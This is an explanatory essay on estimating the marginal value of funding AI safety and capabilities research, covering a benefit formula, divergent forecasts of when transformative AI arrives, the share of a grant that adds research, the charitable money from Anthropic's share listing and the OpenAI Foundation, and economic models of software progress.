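# The marginal value of additional funding for AI research under short and long timelines

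## What the estimate measures and the parts it is made of

The marginal value of funding for AI research is the good that one more dollar of it does. Foundations, governments and private donors need some estimate of this value when they choose between funding AI research and funding something else, such as malaria nets. The estimate depends on what the research achieves and on how soon transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. For example, a grant that pays for a five-year doctorate is worth little if transformative AI is three years away, but it may be worth a good deal if there are thirty years left to prepare.

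### Marginal and average value

Suppose a field of research has spent $100 million and lowered the probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) by 100 basis points, or one percentage point. On average, each million dollars reduced the risk by one basis point. But if progress grows with the square root of spending, the first $25 million reduced the risk by 50 basis points, the other $75 million reduced it by only another 50, and the next million will reduce it by about half a basis point. A donor who judged the next million by the average would overestimate its value by a factor of about two.

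The returns curve relates total spending to progress, and the marginal value is its slope at the field's current level of spending. The ratio of marginal to average value equals the curve's elasticity, which is the percentage by which progress rises when spending rises by one percent. A square-root curve has an elasticity of one half at every level of spending, so the average value is always twice the marginal value.

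The average can also understate the marginal value. Suppose a shared testing facility costs $20 million and is useless until it is complete. After $19 million has been spent, the average value of the spending is zero, but the last $1 million adds the facility's full value.

A donor needs the marginal figure because their decision can't change what has already been spent. A field with an excellent record can still have no good use for another dollar, perhaps because everyone able to do the work already has a salary, while a field that has achieved little may lack only the money for computers.

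### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent catastrophes from them. A successful safety grant lowers the probability of catastrophe. A successful capabilities grant brings transformative AI sooner, along with whatever medicines and income it would produce, but it also shortens the time available to make the technology safe. People can therefore disagree about whether the effect of capabilities funding is positive or negative, as well as how large it is, because those who think the danger is small will count the earlier date as a gain, while those who think it is large and that preparation reduces it will count the earlier date as a loss.

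Safety research and product development can overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model a better product, which attracts customers and investment. An estimate for a grant to develop such a method has to include both effects.

### The formula

The expected benefit of a gift of X dollars is a sum over timelines:

**B(X) = Σ_T p(T) × c(T) × r(T) × v(T) × X**

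"Timelines" usually means a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. A single timeline T is one possible date or span of dates, such as "before 2030" or "in the 2030s". The possible timelines should include "never, or not this century", so that the probabilities add up to one.

- p(T) is the probability of the timeline. It is a pure number.
- c(T) is the additional share: the fraction of the grant that pays for research that would not otherwise have happened. It is normally a number between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 if another funder stood ready to pay for the same project and would have done little else of use with the money.
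- r(T) is the change in the outcome per additional dollar of research, which is the slope of the returns curve. For safety research the outcome is the probability of catastrophe, and a convenient unit is basis points of risk removed per million dollars. For capabilities research the outcome is the arrival date, and the unit is days of earlier arrival per million dollars.
- v(T) is the value of one unit of that change, for example lives saved per basis point or per day. For capabilities research it can be negative.

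The units cancel as they should: dollars, times basis points per dollar, times lives per basis point, leave lives.

Multiplying by X is accurate only when the gift is small relative to what the field already spends, because the slope falls as money arrives. In the square-root case above, a second $100 million would remove about 41 basis points, but the formula would give 50. This matters mostly for safety grants, because a million dollars is negligible in a large AI company's budget but noticeable to a small safety group. If a grant has two kinds of effect, the donor needs to calculate a separate sum for each outcome and add the two. When a capabilities grant moves the arrival date, the shift should be counted only in r, because adjusting p as well would count it twice.

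Forecasts of AI progress affect the sum over T only because c, r and v change with the date. If those terms were the same in every timeline, the probabilities would drop out, since they add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a million dollars for safety research has an additional share of 0.5 and removes 0.1 basis points per additional million if transformative AI comes soon, and that the figures are 0.8 and 0.5 if it comes late. The gift then removes 0.05 basis points in the short timeline and 0.4 in the long one. A donor who gives the short timeline an 80% chance expects the gift to remove 0.12 basis points, and a donor who gives it 20% expects 0.33. The first donor would expect more than the second if the gift removed more in the short timeline, which is possible because leverage (the good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true) may well be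 higher when time is short.

### How far apart the forecasts lie

Estimating p(T) requires first choosing the event that T dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi lists several events that people mean when they discuss timelines: the arrival of a system with particular abilities, a visible effect on the physical world, AI systems taking over AI research, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A safety grant must produce its benefits before the point of no return, while the benefits of a capabilities grant begin with effects in the physical world. These two events could happen years apart, in either order.

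It also matters which feature of the distribution a forecaster quotes. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) sets its decisive events in 2027, and many readers took that year for a central estimate. It was the most likely single year at the time of publication, and the forecasters' medians were somewhat later. In a distribution with a long right tail, the most likely year comes before the median, and the formula uses the whole distribution, including the tail.

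The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, has revised its forecasts several times in 2026. It published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) in April. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecasts much further. The panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave very different forecasts. Those on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, fall in between.

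| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely during 2027 |
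| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI (artificial general intelligence): beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
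| Metaculus, undated reading | First "weakly general" AI system | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, undated reading | First "general" AI system | Median November 2030 |

The Metaculus medians have some value, but neither is a date for transformative AI. The events being forecast are odd. As The Decoder describes the weak version, a single system must do things a typical college graduate finds easy, such as solving the mathematics part of the SAT from a picture, and must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger version requires, among other things, passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the Metaculus definition too strict because it requires robotics,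 but also too loose because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help to automate science. The forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI. Another copy of the same Metaculus questions, from July 2026, has medians of August 2028 and October 2032, and it is not clear which pair is more recent.

The expert panel's figure of 2050 is easy to misread. It assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the typical expert gives that an 80% chance. The experts' conditional forecast puts a quarter of the probability before the end of 2039 and three quarters before the end of 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and so an unconditional median in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since it combines medians from separate questions.)

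The different definitions explain only a small part of the gap between this panel and the AI Futures Project. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a more demanding standard of ability than the panel's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues put its probability before 2028 at 35–65%, while the panel gives AGI about 20% by 2039. The panel's definition also requires a commercial product, a limit on cost, and agreement among a majority of the panelists that AGI exists. Those conditions could add some years, but it is hard to see how they could add three decades.

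Most of the gap is disagreement about the world, and the evidence changed between the two forecasts. The panel answered by 11 May. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a report on research inside the AI company Anthropic. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

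They then project the trend forward in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. An exponential fitted to researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. They also ran their full model, kept only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and obtained a median of February 2027. The median is later if the futures must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Several of these methods start from evidence about a single company, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The group published quickly and warns that the work may contain errors, but thinks they are very unlikely to change its main conclusions.

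Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate. METR also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that tests a machine can mark favour tidy tasks, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts assume. Naam finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. He uses little if any Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released comparable detail. METR and Naam are therefore largely describing different companies using different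 measures, and both could be right about what they measured. It is unclear whether faster gains on tidy tests carry over into faster research. Zvi, who shares much of the alarm, still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

The expert panel also has weaknesses. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. This suggests the panel was slow to register recent progress, though it could still be right about 2050.

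The panel's answers also depend on how the question is asked. The institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is Level 8, agriculture is Level 9 and the rise of humans is Level 10. On average, experts gave Level 9 a 24% chance and Level 10 an 11% chance. If an industrial revolution belongs at Level 9, that adds up to a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040, well above the roughly 20% that the panel's AGI forecast implies for 2039. The first figure is a mean and the second is a product of medians, so they need not match, but the impact question is closer to what a donor wants to know.

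The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a donor must allow for the chance of one before using the forecast as p(T). If the chance of arrival in 2027 were 60% without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown that prevents it were 25% (both invented), the figure to use would be 45%. A run of revisions in one direction is a poor reason to move an estimate further in that direction, because a forecaster who could foresee the next revision ought to have made it already. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and finds that they mostly moved towards earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, towards later ones in 2025, and towards earlier ones again from January to April 2026.

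Because the formula is linear in p, a donor faced with conflicting forecasts can calculate the benefit under each one and average the results, weighted by how much trust each forecast deserves. In the hypothetical safety grant above, giving equal weight to forecasts of an 80% and a 20% chance of a short timeline yields 0.225 basis points per million dollars, the same as a single forecast of 50%.

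## What happens to an extra dollar

The next term in the formula, after the probabilities, is c, the additional share. It is hard to observe because it depends on what the laboratory, its other supporters and its staff would have done without the grant, and a donor cannot learn that from receipts, even if they cover every dollar.

### How a grant can fail to add research

Another funder may have been ready to pay. Suppose a laboratory applies to two foundations for the same project. If the first one pays, the second keeps its money, and the effect of the first grant depends on what the second foundation then does. Let q be the probability that another funder would have covered the project, and let s be the share of the freed money that this funder goes on to spend on equally good research that had no other backer. The additional share is then

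**c = 1 − q(1 − s)**

If q is 0.8 and s is 0.25 (both invented values), c is 0.4. If all the freed money goes to comparable research, s is 1 and the first donation keeps its full value, even if the second foundation was certain to pay. A foundation with a fixed annual budget for safety research will probably fund the next project on its list, so s is high. A foundation with more money than it can find projects for will leave the freed money in its endowment, so s is close to zero.

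The recipient's regular donors may also withdraw if they see that the laboratory has two years of money in the bank and decide that somebody else needs them more. Sometimes the laboratory withdraws its own money. When it receives a grant restricted to one project, it can move the general funds it had set aside for that project into its reserves or spend them on a nicer office.

Finally, the money can go to higher pay for people already in the field. When two laboratories with new grants compete for the same specialist, they drive up the specialist's salary, possibly without adding to the total research done.

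A $10 million grant can lose half its effect in these ways without anyone misspending a dollar. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a donor gives the $10 million to a safety laboratory so that it can hire. Without the gift, another foundation would have given the laboratory $3 million. That foundation now spends $1 million of the sum on other safety research that had no funder, and puts $2 million into global health. The laboratory's regular donors give it $2 million less and spend that outside the field too. Total spending on safety research has therefore risen by $6 million. The laboratory has also had to raise salaries, and $1 million of the increase goes to people who would have done the same work for their old pay. That leaves $5 million of additional research, and an additional share of 0.5. (A complete account would also credit the donor with whatever good the $4 million does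 outside the field.)

A simple model shows how large the pay effect can be. Suppose that all spending S goes on wages, everyone earns the same wage w, and a 1% rise in the wage brings in ε% more researchers. The number of researchers L then grows as w^ε. Since S = wL, L grows as S^(ε/(1+ε)), so an extra dollar buys ε/(1+ε) as much researcher time as the average dollar. That fraction is one half if ε is 1 and 0.8 if ε is 4. Over a few months ε is probably small, because nobody can train a new researcher that fast, but over ten years it should be much larger. This is one reason the same grant could have a lower additional share when transformative AI is close. Higher pay is also not always wasted, since it may stop someone from leaving for a job in product development, and ε includes people who stay for this reason.

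A donor can easily count the pay effect twice. If the donor estimates r, the progress per additional dollar, from a field's past spending and achievements, r already reflects rising salaries, so c should leave them out.

Some of the money may not be spent right away. Absorption is the amount of money a field can turn into useful work in a given period with its existing people, compute and organisations. A grant beyond that limit stays in the bank until the recipient can hire or build. The delay does little harm if timelines are long, but if they are short, the money may still be unspent when the work no longer matters.

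GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has one of the simplest programmes to expand, but even its growth is limited because recipients need mobile phones to receive the money. The charity expects a wave of new donations from the AI industry and secured investment this year to build a supply chain for phones at about $15 each, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. A safety laboratory expecting a similar wave would need more researchers and managers, and adding them takes much longer than supplying phones.

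### Who pays for safety research

Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in January 2025 that more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety had come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures gives on the advice of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Todd added that many organisations in the field get about 80% of their budgets from this one source. If a funder of that size withdraws its support, the organisations it funds have few alternatives. The effect of a donation to a well-known safety organisation also depends heavily on whether Coefficient Giving would otherwise have made up the difference.

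Coefficient Giving admits to the concentration. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, quotes a post in which the organisation concedes that it holds a concentrated share of the funding and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.)

Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research grew from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, according to Julian Hazell, who works there. The team making the grants tripled in size over roughly the same period. Hazell says the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. Diminishing returns should have lowered it, so either the 2024 budget left many good opportunities unfunded, or the judgement is too rough to show the decline. The second possibility deserves some weight because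 the grantmakers are judging their own choices, and much of the research they funded is unlikely to have finished.

Even after the expansion, the technical team had three grant investigators in late November 2025, an average of about $47 million in grants each. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had six people making AI grants. Hazell, who knows most of the organisations concerned, estimates from an informal headcount that only roughly 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

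Coefficient Giving also recommends projects to donors other than Good Ventures, and estimates that these are typically "2–5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal dollar for AI safety. The estimate compares the projects with the last grants Good Ventures is willing to make, not with its average grant. These opportunities exist because Good Ventures cannot or will not fund some kinds of work, for legal or reputational reasons, which leaves good projects of those kinds without funding.

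The multiple comes from an organisation that invites outside donors to give through it, so a donor might reasonably adjust it downward. It should also fall as more outside donors act on it, because they will fund the best projects first. If the multiple already accounts for Good Ventures not stepping in, a donor who also raises c for that reason counts the same advantage twice.

Besides philanthropies, AI companies pay for safety research by their own staff, and governments pay for some as well. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched a grant programme called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of public and private partners, including Anthropic. That is much less than Coefficient Giving's technical grants, but a government has its own reviewers and can reach university departments that have never applied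 to a private foundation.

### The money behind Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the offering sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. A $10 million gift for capabilities research at such a company would add almost nothing to its spending on that research, since the company could already afford anything it thought worth doing. The listing's effect on safety research is much less certain, and depends on how much of their new wealth the company, its founders and its staff give away, and to whom.

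On the day of the listing, TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments could be worth about $156 billion at a share price of roughly $95. As Canelakes explains, the estimate includes $80 billion of stock in the company's new Public Benefit Fund, about $23 billion of stock that employees have pledged, and about $53 billion from the company's match on those pledges. It excludes the founders' personal pledges.

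All of these sums change with the share price, which fell from $111.50 at the opening to $87.64 at the close on 23 November. At that closing price, the TechCrunch total is about $144 billion. The table uses the same price for every pool, with the published estimates for staff, match and founders scaled to it.

| Pool | Approximate value | Status | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Shares contributed to a company that Anthropic wholly owns | No timetable announced |
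| Staff pledges | $21 billion | About half of staff take part in the programme | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match on staff pledges | $49 billion | Depends on the staff donations | With the staff donations |
| Founders' pledges of 80% of their equity | $118 billion | Not legally binding | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* puts the combined commitments at roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares.

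The fund is the largest pool apart from the founders' pledges. It already holds 5% of Anthropic, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. But Anthropic still owns the fund, which has no deadline for paying out. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular populations and help for workers whom AI displaces. It also explains that AI safety research stays inside the company because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. So the fund may well do a lot of good, but there is currently little reason to expect much of its money to reach safety researchers outside Anthropic.

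The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US regulator on 26 October, also sets up a special share that has no economic value but gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. The founders could therefore keep their pledges without giving up those votes.

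Staff donations are likely to arrive sooner, and the company's match makes them much larger. The company donates three shares for each share given by a longer-serving employee and one for each share given by a newer employee. If the matching shares go to the same recipient, a safety organisation receives $4 million when a longer-serving employee gives it $1 million. Each dollar the employee gives can then add well over a dollar to safety research funding, provided the company would not have given its $3 million to safety research anyway. If the employee has already pledged the stock to charity in general, the company will pay the match whichever charity the employee picks, so the employee only has to decide where all $4 million should go.

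Most of this stock cannot be sold or given away yet. The usual lock-up, a period after a listing when insiders may not sell, lasts up to 180 days for staff, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though they may be able to sell some of their shares after about 180.

Anthropic employees have already donated some of their stock to charity. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports a $2 billion expense in the prospectus for matching the shares they donated in August 2026. The company settled it in October with about 28 million non-voting shares. Given the matching ratios, employees must have donated between about $0.7 billion and $2 billion themselves. Researchers may not have received any of this, because many donors use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them their tax deduction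 at once and lets them choose the charities later. These funds have no annual payout requirement. They held over $326 billion in the United States in the 2024 financial year, and more than a third of the accounts make no grants in any given year.

Anthropic has also announced commitments outside safety research: $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area.

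How much of the staff money goes to safety depends on a few thousand individual decisions. Many of the employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, and whose members also give to global health and animal welfare. Suppose that a tenth of the staff pledges and the match goes to AI safety over five years (both the share and the period are invented). At the November price, that tenth would be $7 billion, or $1.4 billion a year, ten times what Coefficient Giving granted for technical safety in 2025. At $47 million per investigator, placing $1.4 billion a year would take 30 investigators, the low end of Hazell's estimate of the number of evaluators in the world.

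The field might manage with fewer grantmakers if it made larger grants, because a $20 million grant does not take ten times as long to assess as a $2 million grant. But larger grants need organisations that can use them, so the amount of funding the field can absorb would then depend on how fast laboratories can grow.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owned about 26% of OpenAI in spring 2026. The stake was worth roughly $220 billion at the valuation of the time, comparable to all the Anthropic pools together. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced an initial $25 billion commitment by the foundation to work on health and what it calls AI resilience, with no deadline for giving out the money.

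The OpenAI Foundation now lists curing diseases, AI resilience, and support for civil society as its three programmes. AI resilience is the closest to safety research, and it covers technical work to increase AI's benefits as well as reduce its risks. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board. The foundation's other announcements that month concerned voice technology, public data for health, and forecasts for small farmers. A donor would be unwise to count either the stake or the $25 billion commitment as money for safety research, but even a few percent of that commitment would make the resilience programme one of the largest funders in the field.

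### Whether people are scarcer than money

Some grantmakers conclude that the field has enough money but too few people. Coefficient Giving admitted in its review of 2024 that its spending on technical safety had grown too slowly, partly because senior staff were hard to hire. Tyler John, a grantmaker at the Effective Institutions Project who used to work at Coefficient Giving, recalls seeing plausibly fundable proposals rejected or left waiting too long, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly.

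Coefficient Giving's growth in 2025 is rough evidence that a shortage of evaluators had limited its grantmaking more than a shortage of money or good researchers. When the team tripled, the volume of grants rose almost in step, and the team thinks the quality held. If money had been the limit in 2024, the extra staff would mostly have produced better-informed rejections. A shortage of good researchers would have left the larger team with little worth funding, and the quality of the grants would have dropped.

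This is only one case, though, and the funder could have hired more people because it had already decided to spend more. The supply of good proposals may also have grown in 2025 for unrelated reasons. Most of the testimony comes from grantmakers, some of whom were recruiting when they gave it. Even if a shortage of evaluators limited grantmaking at $140 million a year, a shortage of experienced research leaders might well limit it at $1.4 billion.

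Because evaluators are scarce, giving to a fund whose staff already have more money than they can place achieves little until the fund hires. Paying for a project that Coefficient Giving has already assessed and plans to support is not much better, because it frees money, which Coefficient Giving has, but not the staff time already spent. A donation adds much more if the donor finds and checks a project that no fund would have reached, or pays for more evaluators when there is unspent money for them to direct. Funding salaries can therefore partly relieve the shortage, though it can't produce an experienced evaluator within a month.

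The new wealth will not automatically solve this. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that philanthropic money is hard to deploy. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy. Coefficient Giving expects to grow. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot, partly to spend faster, but that he did not expect it to dominate.

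### Work that large funders avoid

The claim that money is plentiful applies mainly to research that large foundations like to fund. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it cannot legally fund political campaigns, and the law tightly restricts its support for lobbying. Todd's survey of January 2025 listed other work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups. Many think tanks outside the United States were also affected because they feared appearing to be controlled by an American funder. Some of this may have changed since.

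Much of the Anthropic money will carry similar restrictions. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and US law bars charities from spending employees' donated stock on election campaigns. Individuals can spend their own money on things that foundations and donor-advised funds cannot, and a large foundation would almost certainly not have paid for those things otherwise.

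Some political work is well funded. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Groups that want to stop or pause the development of advanced AI probably have the least access to new money. Transformer says it is reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI, for example, will receive little from sales of Anthropic stock. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests.

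A high additional share is not enough to make a grant worthwhile. Large funders may avoid a project because it is too controversial for them, or because they have looked at it and think it would fail or backfire. In the first case, an independent donor has an advantage. In the second, c is close to 1 but r may be zero or negative. The donor has to find out why the large funders declined, but those funders don't always give their reasons.

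### Donors with a stake in the result

The strongest concern about Anthropic money involves the organisations that check on Anthropic. The company's safety policy calls for independent bodies to review its claims about risk, and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of that policy, has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Karnofsky's own connections illustrate how small the field is, since he co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president.

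METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic this year, accepts no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says it has usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does take money from large AI companies. Transformer found no published policy on donations from AI company employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI.

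Conflicts of interest can also influence funding without anyone intending it. Employees who own shares will tend to favour research that makes AI safer without slowing it down, and they may sincerely believe that this is the best research to fund. Many people at the organisations they support share their outlook anyway. Coefficient Giving is not wholly independent either, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that he and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it personally.

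In the formula, a conflict of interest lowers r for the conflicted donor's gift. A review of Anthropic's safety claims is worth less if outsiders don't believe it, and losing their trust could also damage the reviewer's earlier work. Money from a donor with no ties to the industry is worth more to an organisation such as METR, which cannot replace it with donations from Anthropic's executives, however rich they become.

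### Planning around promised money

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, financed a charity called the Future Fund, which promised large grants to AI safety and related causes. By some recollections the fund roughly doubled the money available for AI safety, and people left their jobs to start new organisations. When FTX collapsed a few months later, in 2022, the promised money disappeared, and the bankruptcy estate tried to recover some of the grants that charities had already received. Funding for AI safety was back to its old level, but with many more applicants, so funders could be much choosier.

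Anthropic is a different case, with real products and revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens and has written about the coming donations, argues that even if the whole industry crashed, nobody would claw back gifts of stock that employees had earned legitimately. But the gifts could still be smaller or arrive later than a charity had planned for, or go to someone else. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder, and that mid-sized donors have an outsize role to play. An organisation that hires permanent staff in early 2027 based on a pledge takes much the same risk as those that hired in 2022, even though the donor is more trustworthy.

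The same caution applies to donors who wonder whether the new money makes their own unnecessary. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that Anthropic-linked money reaches the field in time to fund a given project, and a 40% chance that its owners would then choose that project. Then q is 0.24. If the owners would otherwise leave the money idle, s is zero and the additional share of a gift to the project is 0.76. A donor who assumed the pledged money would arrive in time would put q at 0.4 and the additional share at 0.6, undervaluing the gift by about a fifth.

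## How far progress in AI capabilities depends on money

Once a donor knows how much research a grant adds, the next term to estimate is r, which for capabilities research is how many days sooner advanced AI arrives per million dollars. AI companies already spend so much on capabilities that r is tiny for a typical grant. It can be much larger for a few kinds of research, and close to zero when something other than money limits progress.

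### What the money buys

AI companies spend their research budgets on people, data and computing power (compute). Training compute is used for the run that produces the final model. Experimental compute, which makes up most of the total, is used for trial runs that show researchers which ideas work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. Data has become a large expense too. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

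Better software lowers the training compute a company needs to reach a given level of ability. Researchers therefore multiply training compute by software efficiency and call the result effective compute. Doubling the efficiency should have the same effect as doubling the compute.

Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. An older set of slides, *AI accelerating AI progress*, breaks growth of about fourfold a year into a threefold rise in spending and a 1.3-fold fall in the cost of computing. Most of the growth has therefore come from larger budgets. Money affects software less directly, because it pays for researchers and experiments that may not find an improvement.

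### The research equation

Economists often describe this second process with an equation from the growth theorist Charles Jones:

**Growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)**

A is the efficiency of the software, R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the effort, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. λ may change over time. In a piece listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that models of very rapid AI progress leave out the technology for doing research in parallel.

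The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays constant, efficiency's growth rate halves by the time efficiency has quadrupled.

Progress stays steady only if research effort (R) grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. In that case, the growth rate of software efficiency (A) equals λ/β times the growth rate of R. A donor needs to know λ to estimate the initial effect of extra effort, and λ/β to estimate the lasting effect. A permanent 1% increase in effort raises the growth rate of A by λ% at first, but the boost fades as the extra progress makes further improvements harder. Eventually, A is λ/β% higher than it would have been and grows no faster than before.

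*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard evidence that β is positive. It found that across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while output per researcher fell sharply. For example, doubling computer chip density at the regular pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

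This is compatible with good returns to chip research. If density doubled every two years for forty years, it grew about a million-fold on an 18-fold increase in effort, which puts λ/β near 5. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* makes a related objection that the word "harder" assumes constant exponential growth is the natural benchmark, and it is unclear why it should be.

For AI software, λ/β appears to be much lower. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill estimate it at about 0.95 for OpenAI. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho 2026) reviews the published estimates and finds that they are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. They also depend on how fast software has been improving, which is disputed.

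### Estimates of software progress

Algorithmic progress is usually measured by how much the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. A 2024 study led by Ho estimated that it fell by a factor of three per year, based on language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses newer data, combining the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability score. It estimates how far the score rises with compute alone from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes, and attributes the rest of the industry's gains to better software. It estimates that software improves sixfold a year, but the figure depends heavily on the family used, with Llama 2 implying fourfold and Llama 3.1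 twentyfold. The less a family's score rises with compute, the more of the industry's gains the method attributes to software.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured ability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. They obtained a figure of about 3.5-fold.

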